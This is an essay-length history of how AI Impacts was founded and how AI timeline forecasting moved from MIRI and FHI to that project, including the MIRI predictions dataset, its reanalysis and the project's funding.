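# The founding of AI Impacts and the move of AI prediction research from MIRI and FHI, 2011–2016

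## AI forecasting at MIRI and FHI before 2014

Katja Grace and Paul Christiano started the research project AI Impacts in 2014 to work out when and how machines might match human intelligence. Over the previous three years, two small organisations, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University, had collected old predictions about AI, polled experts and debated how useful this evidence was. AI Impacts took up much of their data and many of their questions.

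The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, was a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI systems more capable than people. It was called the Singularity Institute until early 2013. The name change came after the 2012 Singularity Summit, its yearly conference, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Luke Muehlhauser ran MIRI from 2011 to 2015 and did much of its forecasting work himself. Kaj Sotala was a researcher there, and Grace worked there part-time.

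The philosopher Nick Bostrom led Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which closed in 2024. Stuart Armstrong worked on AI predictions there, and Bostrom and another philosopher, Vincent Müller, polled AI experts.

The two groups' work overlapped. The first paper on the collected predictions, Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), had one author from each group. MIRI spent more than 100 hours commenting on drafts of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). The economist Robin Hanson, a research associate at FHI, had a long written argument with MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky about how suddenly AI might outgrow human control, and MIRI published it as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

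Both groups wanted to predict when human-level AI would arrive because they thought it could transform society and might be extremely dangerous, and the right preparations depended on how much time was left. A group that expected such machines in eighty years could train students and wait for better theory, but if it expected them in fifteen, it would have to rely on the people and ideas it already had. MIRI considered this part of "strategic research", its name for work on how the future with AI is likely to unfold and what to do about it. Timelines were one strategic variable, and another was takeoff speed, meaning how quickly AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

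### Dates, medians and "human level"

A timeline prediction gives a date for some AI milestone. A famous example, recorded in the *Timeline of AI timelines*, is the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon's 1965 prediction that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Armstrong predicted in 2007 that AI would arrive in 2207, a date he later disowned. Some informed people would not name a date, such as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who said in a 2009 conversation with Yudkowsky that AI was plausibly thousands of years away. He has since written in *On being wrong about AI* that he should have taken more seriously the prospect of a civilisation-altering change within a decade.

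Forecasters usually summarize such opinions with a median. One person's median is the year by which they think there is a 50% chance that human-level AI will have arrived. For a group, it is the middle answer when the answers are sorted. If five people say 2025, 2030, 2040, 2070 and 2200, the median is 2040, but the average is 2073 because of the one very late answer. The choice between median and average matters because predictions about AI include many such late answers.

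Defining the event being forecast is a harder problem. AI Impacts (2014) defined human-level AI as AI that can reproduce, approximately, everything a human can do, and added that several variants need distinguishing. Müller and Bostrom asked instead about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Muehlhauser (2015), in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, tried to give a more precise definition, under which a machine would match the median paid worker in 95% of the occupations that the US government lists, after at most six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost.

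Every number in that definition could be set differently. Muehlhauser noted that someone worried about jobs might prefer a threshold of 70% of occupations at human cost. Someone worried about losing control of AI might look only at a few jobs, such as AI research, computer security and negotiation, and require the skill of the 90th-percentile worker at any price. Machines meeting these two definitions could arrive decades apart. Few forecasters had specified which kind of machine they meant, so comparing their dates did not reliably show whether they agreed. A machine that has only just reached human level at its worst occupation will also probably be far above human level at most others.

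### The work of 2011–2014

Muehlhauser and the Singularity Institute commissioned and paid for a search of the online literature by Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter. The search produced a spreadsheet of 257 predictions about AI from 1950 to 2012, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Sotala sorted the predictions into categories. Armstrong then reduced each dated prediction to a single year, taking the midpoint of any range, and published the data both with and without his own estimates so that others could try a different rule for choosing the year.

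Muehlhauser's post *When Will AI Be Created?* (2013) was the most widely read of MIRI's forecasting pieces, with about 15,500 page views by early 2014. He found problems with each of the available forecasting methods. Grace later condensed his argument in *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* (2014), written for an online reading group on Bostrom's book. According to her summary, surveys of experts probably drew too many optimists, and research on expertise suggested that experts would be bad at this kind of question anyway. Forecasters could extrapolate the falling price of computing power, but AI also needs software, which looked like the bottleneck. Software progress is less steady than hardware progress and harder to measure.

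Muehlhauser also listed events that could upset any trend, including an end to Moore's law (the long-running doubling of transistors on a chip), the exhaustion of easy discoveries, the collapse of society, a decision to hold back for safety, and breakthroughs in neuroscience. Another was a "tipping point in development incentives", where AI becomes profitable enough to attract far more money. Two years later he wrote that this tipping point had arguably been under way when he made the list.

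Muehlhauser concluded in 2013 that nobody should be confident that human-level AI would take less than 30 years (until 2043) or more than 100 (until 2113). This is advice about confidence more than a forecast, and it is compatible with almost any outcome. In 2015 he gave a 70% chance that HLMI was between 10 and 120 years away, but warned that if he forgot that answer and someone asked again, he might well say 15 to 90. The 2013 post also named four ways to do better: put explicit numbers on predictions, pool many people's judgements, look for concrete signposts along the way, and break a large question into smaller ones. MIRI's blog (2013) followed up on the first two within days.

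Benja Fallenstein, a MIRI research associate, and Alex Mennen, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, took a different line in "Predicting AGI: What can we say when we know so little?" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, another term for roughly human-level AI.) They did not try to date AGI. They asked when people would first have a clear idea of how much work remained, or, in the image that MIRI's announcement *New Paper* (2013) quotes, when the plane would start taxiing to the runway. For this waiting time they proposed a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that something takes longer than a time *t* falls as a power of *t*:

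P(T > t) = (m / t)^α, for t greater than the minimum m.

As an invented example, suppose the clock starts in 1956, the taxiing has not begun by 2013 (so m = 57 years), and α = 1. The chance of still waiting after a further *s* years is then 57 / (57 + s). The median further wait is 57 years, but there is a 15% chance that the wait ends within ten years and a 25% chance that it lasts more than 171. A bell curve with the same median and a standard deviation of 20 years would put the chance of it ending within ten years below 1%. Fallenstein and Mennen concluded that, in practice, a Pareto distribution gives much more weight to short-term strategies than a less skewed distribution with the same median. That conclusion depends on the choice of curve, and they indicated in their title that they had little to base that choice on.

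### Five famous predictions

In May 2014, when AI Impacts was already getting started, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh published the most ambitious piece of this work, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. They wanted a general way to judge a prediction before its outcome is known. They counted any falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction and sorted predictions into four types: dates and outcomes, scenarios ("if this happens, that will follow"), plans ("if someone tries this, it will work"), and claims about the whole field, such as that AI is impossible.

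Armstrong and colleagues mostly used tools that identify what a prediction depends on. One, which they devised themselves, is to imagine that history had gone a little differently and ask whether the model behind the prediction would still hold. Hanson had extrapolated from the dates of the agricultural and industrial revolutions to predict an AI revolution. But with a different climate, or less coal in Europe, those revolutions could easily have come at other times, so the pattern looks fragile. Moore's law holds up better, since it is hard to think of a small change that would have broken it while technological civilisation carried on. The test depends on the examiner's own view of what could have happened, and it was meant to locate disagreements rather than settle them.

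They also separated "grind" from "insight". Grind is work that can be finished with enough effort and money, and managers can often estimate how long it will take. Insight requires an idea nobody has had yet. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, an unproven conjecture about prime numbers, because it is hard to see how anyone could predict the date of a proof. If building human-level AI is a similar problem, any predicted date should have very wide error bars.

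The paper repeats the 2012 paper's finding that experts' predicted dates look much like everyone else's. Grace (2016) later reported an error in that result. The rest of the paper consists of five case studies.

The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave the field its name, came from some of the best-qualified people of the time, including John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and Claude Shannon. They had built or studied real computing systems and had divided the problem sensibly. They expected ten people to make a significant advance in one summer on at least one of several problems, including getting machines to use language and form abstractions. Armstrong and colleagues judged this prediction very wrong and wrote that none of the tasks had been completed even by 2014. That no longer holds for language. In 1965 Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in computing, compared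 AI research to alchemy and predicted that the optimism of the day would fade because computers could not cope with ambiguity and context. He went too far in suggesting that digital computers were near their limit, but he was largely right about the following decades, even though the Dartmouth group had seemed better qualified to predict them.

Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) was easier to test, because it made many predictions for 2009. Armstrong and colleagues split them into 172 statements and had nine volunteers judge them in random order, allowing two extra years for a prediction to come true. Of 531 judgements, 42% were "true" or "weakly true" and 46% were "false" or "weakly false"; the rest could not be classified. A second group of volunteers, working without blinding or randomisation, judged the predictions more harshly. Armstrong and his colleagues thought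 42% was impressive for such specific claims, although they had no other forecaster to compare Kurzweil with. Reviews that Kurzweil commissioned had scored him at 102 out of 108 and 127 out of 147. Armstrong's group concluded that his model of steady exponential progress in computing was more trustworthy than his judgement.

The paper's remaining two cases did not concern dates. One was John Searle's "Chinese room" (1980), a thought experiment meant to show that a program could converse without understanding anything. The paper drew from it the testable claim that AI built on hand-written symbols would fail, and counted that claim as correct. The other was Steve Omohundro's 2008 argument that AI systems of almost any design would seek to protect themselves and acquire resources. The paper accepted that such systems *could* behave this way but found that the claim that they "very likely would"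 needed extra assumptions.

Their general lessons were that predictors are overconfident, that explicit models beat intuition, and that timeline predictions contain little useful information. Five cases chosen for their fame are weak evidence for these lessons on their own. For the second lesson, they also relied on earlier psychological research, which had found that experts do badly without prompt feedback. Someone who predicts AI for 2040 has to wait until then for feedback.

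### What the work had bought

In February 2014 Muehlhauser reviewed MIRI's 2013 strategic research and its writing that explained older ideas. The organisation had produced a dozen papers and book chapters, 23 analysis posts and 16 interviews with experts that year. Most of the work that aimed to learn something new had changed his opinions only slightly. Evidence that pins down a strategic variable, such as the date of human-level AI, is hard to find without a lot of work, and he thought people had already done most of the easy research. He wrote that researchers had to be prepared to do ten PhD theses' worth of work for one "2:1 Bayesian update".

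A 2:1 update doubles the odds of a claim, so a probability of 50% becomes 67%. That is a modest shift for ten theses. The figure was a guess, and Muehlhauser said that MIRI did not yet have a quantitative way to measure what its research achieved. He was more concrete about the time the work took, which was between 10 and 60 hours for an in-depth post and only a few hours for an interview. Outsiders also did not take up open questions unprompted. After Yudkowsky raised the question of how fast algorithms improve, MIRI had to commission Grace's report on it.

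Muehlhauser argued that AI forecasting was difficult, but that the stakes were high enough that people should try harder and bring in more researchers. He thought MIRI itself, however, should mostly write up what was already known and describe open questions for others to study, and MIRI cut its strategic research that year.

In September 2014, after running some rough comparisons on the prediction dataset for the reading group, Grace wrote that so little research existed on these questions that people could still learn interesting things without much effort.

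## How AI Impacts was founded, from the organisations' own records

By the time Grace wrote that, she and Paul Christiano already had a website for such research. Christiano was then a computer science PhD student at the University of California, Berkeley, and a research associate at MIRI, as Stafforini notes in *Paul Christiano on cause prioritization*. The site grew out of two developments that at first had little to do with each other. MIRI was moving its money and staff out of strategic research, and Grace and Christiano were looking for better ways to compare philanthropic causes.

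### MIRI turns to mathematics

MIRI used to run a yearly conference and courses in rational thinking alongside its research. Singularity University later took over the conference, and the courses became a separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). When MIRI (2013) explained its strategy for the year in April 2013, it regarded research as its only remaining job. After dozens of hours of planning and advice from more than 20 outsiders, it had decided to do less public outreach and to shift its research towards the mathematics of "Friendly AI", an AI that can keep improving itself without losing humane values. A typical problem was the "Löbian obstacle". If a machine rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is safe, it has to rely on the proofs its successor will make, and a theorem by the logician Martin Löb makes that hard to justify.

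MIRI still thought that good strategic research was very valuable. Its researcher Carl Shulman was going to spend nearly all of 2013 on it, and Yudkowsky had just spent most of three months on it. But MIRI planned to spend only a minority of its research budget this way, mainly because such work was hard to buy. Few people had the knowledge and ability to do it, and newcomers could not easily catch up because nobody had clearly written up most of the existing analysis. MIRI also thought it had an edge over others in Friendly AI theory, and it expected academics to respond better to mathematics. Many academics did not share the assumptions behind strategic research, but a mathematician could take an interest in a clearly stated problem without caring about AI. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, commented on a draft of one result within hours of MIRI posting it.

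These reasons concern how hard it was to get strategic research done and read, not how important it was. One or two people could start to fix the lack of clear write-ups without a large budget, and AI Impacts later took on that job.

In October 2013 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, met Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky to question them about MIRI's plans. He brought two other critics, one of them Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of Anthropic. *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (Open Philanthropy, 2014) records the discussion, most of which was about whether MIRI's mathematical work would make real AI systems any safer. Muehlhauser also explained why he had switched from strategy to technical work at the start of the year. He thought nobody else would begin the technical work, and he expected some strategic insights to come only from trying to build safe systems,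 not from armchair philosophy. He had also found that technical problems attracted more brilliant people than strategy did, and he then tried to interest them in strategy. He was starting a reading group on a draft of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and bringing in participants from MIRI's mathematics workshops.

Muehlhauser added that MIRI had spent most of its history on strategy, community-building and rationality training, and that other groups now did this work, namely CFAR, the Centre for Effective Altruism and FHI. When Karnofsky asked what "Paul" was working on, Muehlhauser said that Paul was developing a piece of mathematical logic from a MIRI workshop. So a year before AI Impacts appeared, Christiano's work for MIRI was part of the programme MIRI was expanding and was unrelated to forecasting.

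MIRI went further in June 2014. In *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), it planned to finish a few pending strategic projects and then do less of this work, leaving most of it to FHI, "plus CSER and FLI if they hire researchers, plus some others". CSER is the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge University. FLI is the Future of Life Institute, a new organisation that MIRI associated with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In the plan, MIRI did not mention a forecasting website, and it mentioned Christiano only once, as the lead organiser of SPARC, a camp it helped to fund for mathematically talented teenagers.

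In March 2015 MIRI reported that it had cut back as planned, publishing 15 strategic analyses and five papers in 2014, far fewer of each than in its previous review. The number of interviews rose to 54, but nearly all had begun in 2013 or early 2014. MIRI stopped prioritising them in mid-2014 because each new interview seemed to add less. One of the five papers was Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh's study of famous predictions, which was partly FHI's work. Meanwhile MIRI's full-time technical staff had grown from one researcher to four.

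### An experiment in ranking causes

AI Impacts says in a short history of itself that it began as an experiment in judging the priority of different philanthropic causes "using structured arguments and iterative discussion". The founders turned to AI risk when they realised how little anyone had researched or documented the relevant considerations, even though many decisions, including their own, depended on them. They also saw many useful projects that nobody had done. At the same time, they replaced the structured arguments, a format they now called fragile, with a more forgiving "knowledge web".

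Ranking causes, or "cause prioritization", was a central interest of effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Donors who do this compare whole areas, such as malaria, farm animals and pandemics, before looking at particular charities. A structured argument might set out the case for one area as a chain of claims, so that people can dispute and revise each one.

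AI Impacts does not explain in its history why the format was fragile, but an invented example suggests one likely reason. Suppose the case for funding work on AI risk depends on five independent claims, each with an 80% chance of being true. The chance that all five are true is about 33%. If a critic persuades everyone that one claim has only a 40% chance, the chance falls to about 16%, and a reader who rejects that claim entirely has no reason to accept the conclusion. In a web of separate pages, a mistake about the cost of computers does not affect the page about expert surveys, but somebody still has to combine the pages to answer the original question.

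No write-up of the experiment seems to survive, but Grace and Christiano published other work on cause prioritization at the time. Christiano had written an essay arguing that cause prioritization was itself the best cause, and *The case of the missing cause prioritisation research*, a later post on a forum for effective altruists, recommends it as a good statement of the argument. On 26 March 2014 Grace, then a research assistant at MIRI, questioned him about the subject by email. They published the exchange unedited as *Conversation with Paul Christiano on Cause Prioritization Research* (Christiano and Grace, 2014), with a warning that they were a couple and that readers should treat his inclusion as an expert with some scepticism.

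Christiano thought that early research of this kind would be useful mainly for teaching people how to do it, including whom to consult, how to combine conflicting opinions, and how confident an answer to expect. He noted that few people pay for expensive groundwork that mostly benefits others. He thought the most obviously good next step was to take small questions about particular causes and thoroughly gather the evidence and expert opinion on each. This approach, applied to questions about AI, is close to a plan for AI Impacts. He also said that arguments about the impacts of AI had already changed some donors' decisions, but he expected most of their benefit to come after people had worked them out more carefully.

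Grace was still working on cause prioritisation when the site went up. On 5 September 2014, the same week that MIRI announced the site, she published *Cause prioritization research* (Grace, 2014) with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. It was a brief investigation of who did such research, who paid for it and who used it, and it drew on help from Nick Beckstead and conversations with eight people. In 2015 she and Christiano also ran a small funding scheme, the Impact Purchase. Christiano and Grace (2015) explained in *Impact evaluations* that applicants had to give a clear argument for the good their project had done, and that the judges would be relatively pessimistic about anything they could not observe. The scheme resembled the experiment that AI Impacts describes in its use of explicit argument, but it judged individual projects rather than whole causes.

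### Small questions and revisable pages

On 1 September 2014, Muehlhauser (2014) announced the new site in *MIRI's September newsletter*, listing it among the month's other updates as a website about AI by Christiano and Grace. It attracted more attention in January 2015, after a donor had given MIRI money specifically to improve it. According to MIRI's *An improved "AI Impacts" website*, MIRI worked with the two founders to move the old pages to a sturdier platform and revise some of them. MIRI described Christiano there as a frequent collaborator and Grace as a part-time MIRI researcher.

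*The AI Impacts Blog* (Grace 2015) opened the project's blog on 9 January. One of its two premises is that the details of how human-level AI arrives matter. People would prepare differently if they had seven years than if they had seventy, and a transition lasting a week would pose different problems from one lasting a decade. It also matters whether the first such machines are software copies of human brains or systems that engineers designed from scratch. MIRI had long justified its strategic research in the same way, so few readers from that circle would have objected.

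The other premise is more open to dispute. Grace held that the available data and reasoning can "substantially educate our guesses" about these details. Researchers could follow progress in parts of AI, estimate how much computing hardware would match a human brain, or measure how far extra labour speeds up software progress. Less than a year earlier, Muehlhauser had guessed that it would take ten PhD theses' worth of work to double the odds of a single strategic claim. Both can be right, because a small fact may be easy to find and still do little to narrow down the date of human-level AI.

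The project repeatedly split large questions into smaller ones until it reached one that somebody could answer. Grace gave an example in a podcast interview with Daniel Filan (2021), *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace*. One way to check the claim that AI will probably jump from unimpressive to overwhelming is to ask whether other technologies have made such jumps, and whether AI differs from them in a way that makes a jump more likely. That leads to questions about particular technologies, and eventually to whether there were fairly good cotton gins (machines that separate cotton fibre from seeds) before Eli Whitney's.

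Each page of the site covered one issue or one body of evidence. AI Impacts wanted each page to describe what people knew and draw a reasonable conclusion from it. It planned to keep revising the pages and to state any remaining disagreements. Each page put its conclusion at the top and the support below, so that readers could stop after the conclusion. Grace called the result a brief encyclopedia of "semi-original" research. The blog was for interesting findings that might otherwise get lost among the pages.

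Unlike a journal article, a page of this kind could grow as evidence came in, and Grace and Christiano could publish a table of old predictions without first finishing an argument about the future of AI. They also put the text in the public domain. When a reader on the forum LessWrong complained that the copyright notice looked unfriendly, Grace replied that she and Christiano were only giving up their own rights and that anyone was welcome to use the content, as with Wikipedia. In the same announcement, *AI Impacts project*, she admitted that the site covered only a small fraction of the questions people might have, and joked that for now it suited readers who were tolerant of risk or did not mind which topic they read about.

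The founders wrote for AI researchers, philanthropists who might fund research on AI, and policymakers. They thought public discussion of the long-term effects of AI was fragmented and not very credible. On the blog, Grace added the aim of helping people decide whether preparing for AI deserved priority "over other pressing issues in the world". The earlier experiment had addressed the same question without limiting it to one cause. She was also interested in improving general methods for settling questions and disagreements, and said the project might try out new ones.

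In 2021 Grace told Filan that other people found the low-level answers hard to use unless they were working on the high-level questions themselves and had time to make use of facts about things like cotton gins. She considered a list of arguments for and against sudden progress around human level to be the output most relevant to people trying to prevent an AI catastrophe. The list contains more reasoning than data, which seems to count against an approach built on collecting facts, but Grace thought that arguments and facts both gave readers something concrete that they might not have known and could use as they liked. She found a researcher's overall opinion less useful, since readers had little reason to trust that they would share it.

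Grace also explained how the project was choosing its questions by then. It kept a large spreadsheet of possible projects. In the last serious round, everyone on the staff scored the projects by intuition on how much they would learn about other questions from the answer and how well equipped they were to find it. They then debated the projects they disagreed on. She had found this informative and wanted to do more of it.

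### Paying for a part-time researcher

In its March 2015 review, MIRI promised to write more articles for AI Impacts "until our earmarked funding for that work runs out". It was happy to support such strategic research if someone else paid for it and the work needed little management, but would otherwise put its effort into the technical programme.

Two months later AI Impacts opened a donations page. In *Supporting AI Impacts* (2015), Grace argued briefly that AI was a very big deal, that few people were trying to improve forecasts of it, and that cheap projects could do so. She was applying to her own project the test effective altruists generally use to compare causes: how important they are, how neglected they are, and how easily extra work can make progress. She hoped to put numbers on the claims later.

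Grace (2015) announced in *New funding for AI Impacts* on 4 July that FHI had given $8,700 to support the work until September 2015, and that the Future of Life Institute had given $49,310 for the year after that. Together the grants would pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016, with a little left for workshops and the website. She wrote that the project no longer urgently needed support, and that further donations would probably go to contract work, guest researchers and data collection.

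These sums were small even for this field. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the budgets of MIRI and FHI at about $1 million a year each, roughly twenty times what AI Impacts was running on. AI Impacts' larger grant came from a competition financed by Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making programme connected with GiveWell. The competition, the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, awarded $6.5 million to 37 researchers in its first round, an average of about $176,000, which was more than three times what AI Impacts received.

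The published summary of the grant proposal is also modest. Grace and her colleagues promised to look for cost-effective research projects that could shed light on the future of AI, carry out some of them and publish the results as accessible articles in the public domain. Two projects were already under way, a comparison of the brain with supercomputers and a collection of sudden jumps in the history of technology. The team planned to continue both, publish articles on several other projects and start some new ones. The summary includes no target for the funder to judge success by, such as a number of articles or a question to settle. This is understandable because the project chose its questions as it went along, but it means that what the grant achieved can only really be judged from the studies themselves.

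### How far it was a handoff

AI Impacts can reasonably be described as the heir to earlier forecasting work. Grace worked for MIRI before the site existed and continued to do so afterwards. When *AI Researcher Katja Grace* (Kumar, 2016) profiled her for the Future of Life Institute in September 2016, the institute's grant record still listed her as a research associate at MIRI. MIRI hosted the project, received the donation that paid for the relaunch, and contributed articles. FHI provided money. In June 2015 Grace wrote that the project had spent some time examining MIRI's dataset of AI predictions.

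In October 2015, Muehlhauser wrote that AI Impacts' work builds on that of FHI and MIRI. He had directed much of the earlier research, but by then he had left MIRI for GiveWell, where he worked on the Open Philanthropy Project.

The plans of the time do not describe a "handoff", in which one organisation decides to give up a job and another agrees to take it. In its June 2014 plan, less than three months before the site was announced, MIRI said it would leave strategic research to FHI, CSER and FLI. The phrase "plus some others" could have covered Grace and Christiano. But MIRI would probably have written the plan differently if it had already chosen them as its successors in forecasting, since it named two institutes that might not hire any researchers and mentioned Christiano only in connection with a camp for teenagers.

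The founders' own account supports this. They say they came to AI from a project about philanthropy in general, after noticing how little research there was, and nobody assigned them the subject. Their working method also resembles Christiano's advice on cause prioritization more than MIRI's earlier essays and interviews, although Muehlhauser had also recommended breaking up large questions in 2013.

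The project also never left MIRI. In March 2015 MIRI listed articles for AI Impacts among its own coming work, along with two large pieces of strategy research that it was finishing. MIRI had not really given the work away, since it paid a part-time researcher, housed the project and wrote some of the articles. The source of the money did change. MIRI spent its general funds on mathematics and supported forecasting when a donor asked for it.

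Two of the organisations that MIRI had named to continue this work helped fund AI Impacts. FHI paid for the summer of 2015 and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) for the following year. The arrangement with FLI was recent. When someone asked after the LessWrong announcement whether AI Impacts was collaborating with FLI, Grace answered that it had not done so yet. In the same round, FLI also funded this kind of work outside AI Impacts: a model of which AI safety projects deserve funding, to include probability estimates for the arrival of human-level AI, and a model of the steps by which people might build AI far beyond human ability.

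AI Impacts took over the dataset and many of the questions from MIRI and FHI, so "handoff" is a fair word for those. The word is misleading about the organisations, because MIRI reduced its own forecasting for reasons that did not depend on having a successor, and two people who already worked with MIRI started AI Impacts as a new project, partly with MIRI's help.

### The project and its founders since 2016

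The first large survey of AI researchers, which Grace led in 2016, made the project much better known, and more money followed. By July 2022 AI Impacts had received more than $180,000 from Open Philanthropy, $75,000 from Effective Altruism Funds and more than $450,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to the EA Forum's *AI Impacts (Organisation)*. In December 2022 Harlan Stewart and Grace reported on LessWrong that the team had grown from two to seven full-time staff that year, after more than 250 people applied for jobs. In October 2023 AI Impacts listed four full-time staff, all of whom have since left. As of late 2026, it is still based at MIRI, with Grace as its only researcher and two people in support roles. It lists Christiano among 18 past contributors. He later worked at OpenAI and started the Alignment Research Center in 2021, according to the *Timeline of AI safety*.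 Grace continued the surveys in 2022, 2023 and 2024. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published on 31 October 2025, she defended their methods and wrote that the 2024 results were coming soon. The *FAQ* was the blog's first post since December 2024 and was still its latest in May 2026.

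## Collected predictions and the error found in them

One of the first things AI Impacts worked on was the collection of AI predictions that MIRI had commissioned. Grace and Christiano had edited it by September 2014, when Grace offered the original and edited versions for download in *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*. Armstrong and Sotala had concluded from the original that AI experts and non-experts predict much the same dates. Grace later found that their analysis had not compared the two groups.

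### Turning 95 statements into 95 years

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed the 95 statements in MIRI's collection that gave some kind of date for human-level AI. Hardly any were in a convenient form. Armstrong wrote in a first analysis, *AI timeline predictions*, posted on LessWrong in August 2012, that very few people had named a year and given it a 50% chance. Some gave ranges, some entries were the results of expert polls, and others were about machines a little below human level or far above it.

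Armstrong chose a single year for each statement and called it the "median" estimate. For a range, he used the midpoint, rounded down. If someone had given a year a 50% chance, he used that year, and for a poll he used the median expert's answer. If someone had dated only a partial AI or a superintelligent one, he used that date unchanged, because the list had few predictions of either kind and about the same number of each. Phrases such as "within thirty years" and "during this century" can describe either a range or a deadline, so he read extracts from the sources and judged each case.

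These judgements could change a predicted date by many years. In a 2016 study of early AI forecasts, Muehlhauser found that the mathematician I. J. Good thought in 1965 that it was "more probable than not" that people would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. The predicted date is 1982, roughly the midpoint, if this is treated as a range from 1965 to 2000, or 2000 if it is treated as a deadline.

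In *AI timeline prediction data*, the post that released the spreadsheet, Armstrong asked anyone who tried a different rule to choose their criteria beforehand and report their results whether or not they resembled his.

### What Armstrong and Sotala concluded

The resulting dates varied widely. Gaps of fifty years between experts were common, and seven predictions fell after 2100, including three by people Armstrong and Sotala counted as experts. Armstrong and Sotala took this spread as strong evidence that experts were not predicting well.

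Armstrong and Sotala also subtracted the year in which each person spoke from the year that person predicted, to test the old joke that AI is always the same distance away. In August, Armstrong started with a version of the joke that put AI 20 to 30 years away. He found that this did not quite fit the data but that 15 to 25 years would, with over a third of the predictions in that range. When the paper came out in November, he and Sotala presented 15 to 25 years as the popular belief they were testing. Because the range had already been adjusted to fit the data, the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. They suggested that people might favour this range because a researcher who predicts AI in twenty years gets credit for working on something important and will probably have retired before anyone can check.

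The paper was notable for comparing predictions by experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala attributed 62 of the predictions to experts, meaning people with experience in AI research, software development or a related field, and the other 33 to journalists, writers and amateurs. Armstrong put his own 2007 prediction in the second group. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) placed AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33 (39%). The graphs for the two groups had almost the same shape. The only differences Armstrong had noticed in August were that the non-experts lacked a small bump at fifty years and were rather more likely to go beyond 75. He and Sotala thought the similarity hinted that both groups chose their dates through similar psychological processes, regardless of what the experts knew.

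Finally, they looked at 15 predictions whose dates had already passed. Most were from before the "AI winter" of the 1980s and 1990s, when enthusiasm and funding for the field collapsed. These predictions also clustered at around twenty years ahead. Armstrong had argued in August that well-informed modern experts would be extraordinarily unlikely to reproduce the pattern of their biased and mistaken predecessors. He thought the more likely explanation was that the same biases still affected predictions.

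Armstrong did see one difference, in that none of the failed predictions gave a very long wait. Before the 1990s, nobody in the collection predicted a wait of more than fifty years. He attributed this partly to early sceptics, who tended to say that AI was impossible and so gave no date to plot. The graphs therefore leave out the most pessimistic early opinions and make the early period look more optimistic than it was.

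Armstrong and Sotala found no sign that expertise improved predicted dates. They had expected this from psychological research on the kinds of task experts do well. One LessWrong reader took the August post to mean that all such predictions were noise and should be ignored. Another replied that people who distrust the experts usually trust their own hunches instead, and that the right response was to widen one's range of dates in both directions. The second reader's view was closer to the paper's conclusion, which calls for much more uncertainty about any AI timeline.

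In their study of famous predictions, Armstrong and colleagues supported this finding with a different statistic. After they excluded dates later than 2100, the standard deviation (a measure of spread around the average) was 26 years for expert predictions and 27 for non-expert ones. They had used the same division into 62 and 33, so this was not independent support.

### The edited dataset

In May, AI Impacts (2015) described its own version in *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. The editors had removed the results of large surveys that the original list counted as single predictions, including a 1972 poll that gathered several dozen opinions from British and American computer scientists. They also removed entries that repeated the same data from different sources, entries that were not really about general AI, and some that seemed to have come from a biased search, such as one that would only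 have found early dates. Where the same person had made several predictions less than ten years apart, they dropped the extra ones. Good, for example, made predictions in 1959, 1962, 1965 and 1970, so a list that included all four would count his opinion four times.

The editors added a few predictions they knew of, corrected typing errors, and kept the deleted entries on a separate sheet, with explanations for most of them. These changes reduced the number of dated predictions from 95 to 65.

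AI Impacts also replaced the single year assigned to each statement with two measures. The minimum probable year, or minPY, is the earliest year by which a statement implies that human-level AI is more likely than not. The maximum improbable year, or maxIY, is the latest year at which a statement implies that it is still less likely than not. A statement may provide one or both.

If someone says that AI will arrive in about 2045, the two schemes give the same date. Armstrong would enter 2045, and AI Impacts enters 2045 as both minPY and maxIY, because this person thinks AI goes from unlikely to likely around then.

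The older scheme handles a statement that AI will not be here by 2080 poorly. Armstrong always chose either a year the predictor had named or the midpoint of a range, so he would have had to enter 2080, as if the speaker expected AI in that year. AI Impacts records a maxIY of 2080 and no minPY. The speaker may well think AI unlikely in 2100 too, but has not said so.

Suppose someone said in 2012 that AI would come within 100 years. Armstrong would enter 2062 if he took this as a range and 2112 if he took it as a deadline. AI Impacts would enter a minPY of 2112 and no maxIY. Under either scheme, someone who said "in about 100 years" would get 2112. AI Impacts pointed out that these two speakers probably do not disagree by fifty years, although Armstrong's midpoint could make it seem that they do.

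The newer measures are also biased, with the minPY tending to be too late and the maxIY too early. This is because the year by which a person thinks AI has an even chance of existing cannot be later than the minPY or earlier than the maxIY. If someone says that AI will obviously exist before the year 3000, for example, the minPY is 3000, even though the speaker probably expects AI much sooner. AI Impacts did not claim that its reading of the predictions was better than Armstrong's, but thought it useful to have two independent readings.

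| | Armstrong's single year, original data | Armstrong's single year, edited data | minPY | maxIY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2040 | 2046 | 2067 | 2067 |
| Median | 2030 | 2030 | 2037 | 2033 |

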